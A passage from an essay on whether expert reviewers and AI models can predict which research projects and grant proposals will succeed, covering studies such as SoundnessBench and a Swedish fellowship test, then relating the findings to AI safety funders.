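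The final scores were still opinions, but Wen and colleagues used experimental results. They took pairs of methods that an AI paper had compared, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which had done better on a set of tests. Working in groups of five, 25 experts judged 45 pairs about language models. The majority opinion was right for 48.9% of the pairs, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

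On average, an individual expert agreed with the group's majority 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues note is similar to the agreement at NeurIPS. In a group of five people who were all guessing, each would agree with the majority 69% of the time. The experts agreed only slightly more often than that, and their shared views didn't make them more accurate.

Wen and colleagues then trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It was right for 64.4% of the same 45 pairs and 77% of the full set of 1,585. Without the training, it did no better than chance. On unpublished projects from Si and colleagues' study, it was right 63.6% of the time. On the 45 pairs, it beat the experts by only seven, and the experts spent about nine minutes on each pair. The 77% on the full set is much firmer evidence that past results contain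 patterns that could help predict new ones.

Other groups have taken up the approach. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) builds a similar training set from public leaderboards. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained small models to read a short description of a paper's question and theory and predict which of four tiers of journal had published it. In management research, their best model was right 59% of the time, compared with 42% for the majority opinion of journal editors and editorial board members and 25% for random guessing.

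Prestige differs from quality, however. A model trained on where papers were published will learn a field's fashions along with its good judgement. That would be a serious fault in a tool for finding neglected research, because the leading journals have not been publishing that research.

### AI models as reviewers

A funder could use an AI model only to reject proposals with obvious flaws. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a large AI conference, leaving out the results. It labelled each proposal sound or unsound based on the scores the conference's reviewers gave the full paper.

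With ordinary instructions, 12 AI models approved an average of 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved only 36% of the sound proposals and 20% of the unsound ones. Suppose a funder has 100 applications, half of them sound. With the ordinary instructions, the models would approve 83 applications, 46 of them sound. With the strict ones, they would approve 28, 18 of them sound, and reject the other 32 sound applications. Changing the instructions mostly changed how many proposals the models approved and did little to improve their judgement.

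Individual models differed widely. Under the strict instructions, GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, while Claude Opus 4.6 approved 66% of the sound ones and 28% of the unsound ones. Newer models have since replaced both. Some of the labels may also be an unfair standard for judging the models, because the conference's reviewers had seen the results. But when other experts judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results, the models still approved 65% of those the experts considered unsound.

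Sandström and Thelwall tested AI models on 142 applications for medical research fellowships in Sweden in 1994. They chose models small enough for a funder to run on its own computers, because applications are confidential. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores. The best model, using only titles and summaries, reached 0.33, a little over half the correlation between the experts' own scores.

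Matching those experts may not be a good goal. In 1997, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold analyzed the same applications and showed that women had needed to be substantially more productive than men to get equal scores. A model that predicted the experts perfectly would have reproduced that bias.

The Spanish foundation la Caixa uses AI more cautiously. A model picks out the weakest-looking applications, and two human experts briefly check each one. The foundation rejects an application without a full review only if both experts agree with the model. According to Sandström and Thelwall, this has slightly reduced the number of reviews needed. The reduction is small because the foundation protects itself well against the mistakes that Ho and colleagues found.

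### How far this carries over to AI safety

A safety grant near the funding bar may well make more difference than an NIH grant does. Most NIH applicants have a university post and other places to apply, but someone who has just finished a training programme and needs a stipend to continue in AI safety may have to leave the field if rejected. This difference should shrink as more safety funders appear. The method of comparing winners with near-losers doesn't apply to the largest safety grants, because an organisation that receives $160 million has no near-losers to be compared with.

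Safety funders could be better or worse than the NIH at choosing projects. Open calls for safety proposals bring in some obviously weak applications, which makes choosing easier. But NIH reviewers can look at an applicant's earlier papers in a mature field, while safety grantmakers often judge a new team working on a new agenda, for AI systems that don't exist yet. The patent study suggests that this kind of choice, between whole areas, is hard even in medicine.

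Medical research has also had far more time. The drugs approved between 2000 and 2023 drew on grants awarded from 1980 onwards. If very powerful AI arrives within a few years, safety research won't have decades to prove useful in unexpected places. Additional funding could then help less than the NIH record suggests, particularly for basic research, and choosing work that someone can use soon would matter more.

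The tests by Si, Wen and their colleagues are the closest match in subject. Six of the 43 projects that Si's researchers carried out were about safety, and methods for attacking and defending chatbots are a common topic in empirical safety research. For this kind of work, experts will probably be poor at guessing which of two plausible methods will work better, and a model trained on past results could help. Agent foundations research has no benchmark scores for training such a model.

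The lack of an agreed outcome affects all the accuracy figures. The estimate of 0.2 to 0.3 is for predicting citations. If citations correlate at 0.5 with how much a project improves safety, and reviewers' scores track safety only through qualities that also attract citations, then the scores' accuracy for safety would be only 0.10 to 0.15. Safety reviewers could do better by considering what improves safety even if it doesn't attract citations, but nobody has followed rejected safety applicants to find out.

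A funder that makes many small grants could start collecting this evidence by choosing by lottery among applications near its funding bar. It would need about 93 winners and 93 losers to have a good chance of detecting that a grant raises some outcome from 30% to 50%. BlueDot Impact made more grants than that in 2026 alone. The outcome could be as simple as whether the applicant is still working on AI safety two years later. This wouldn't measure the quality of the research, but it would show whether the money had made a difference.
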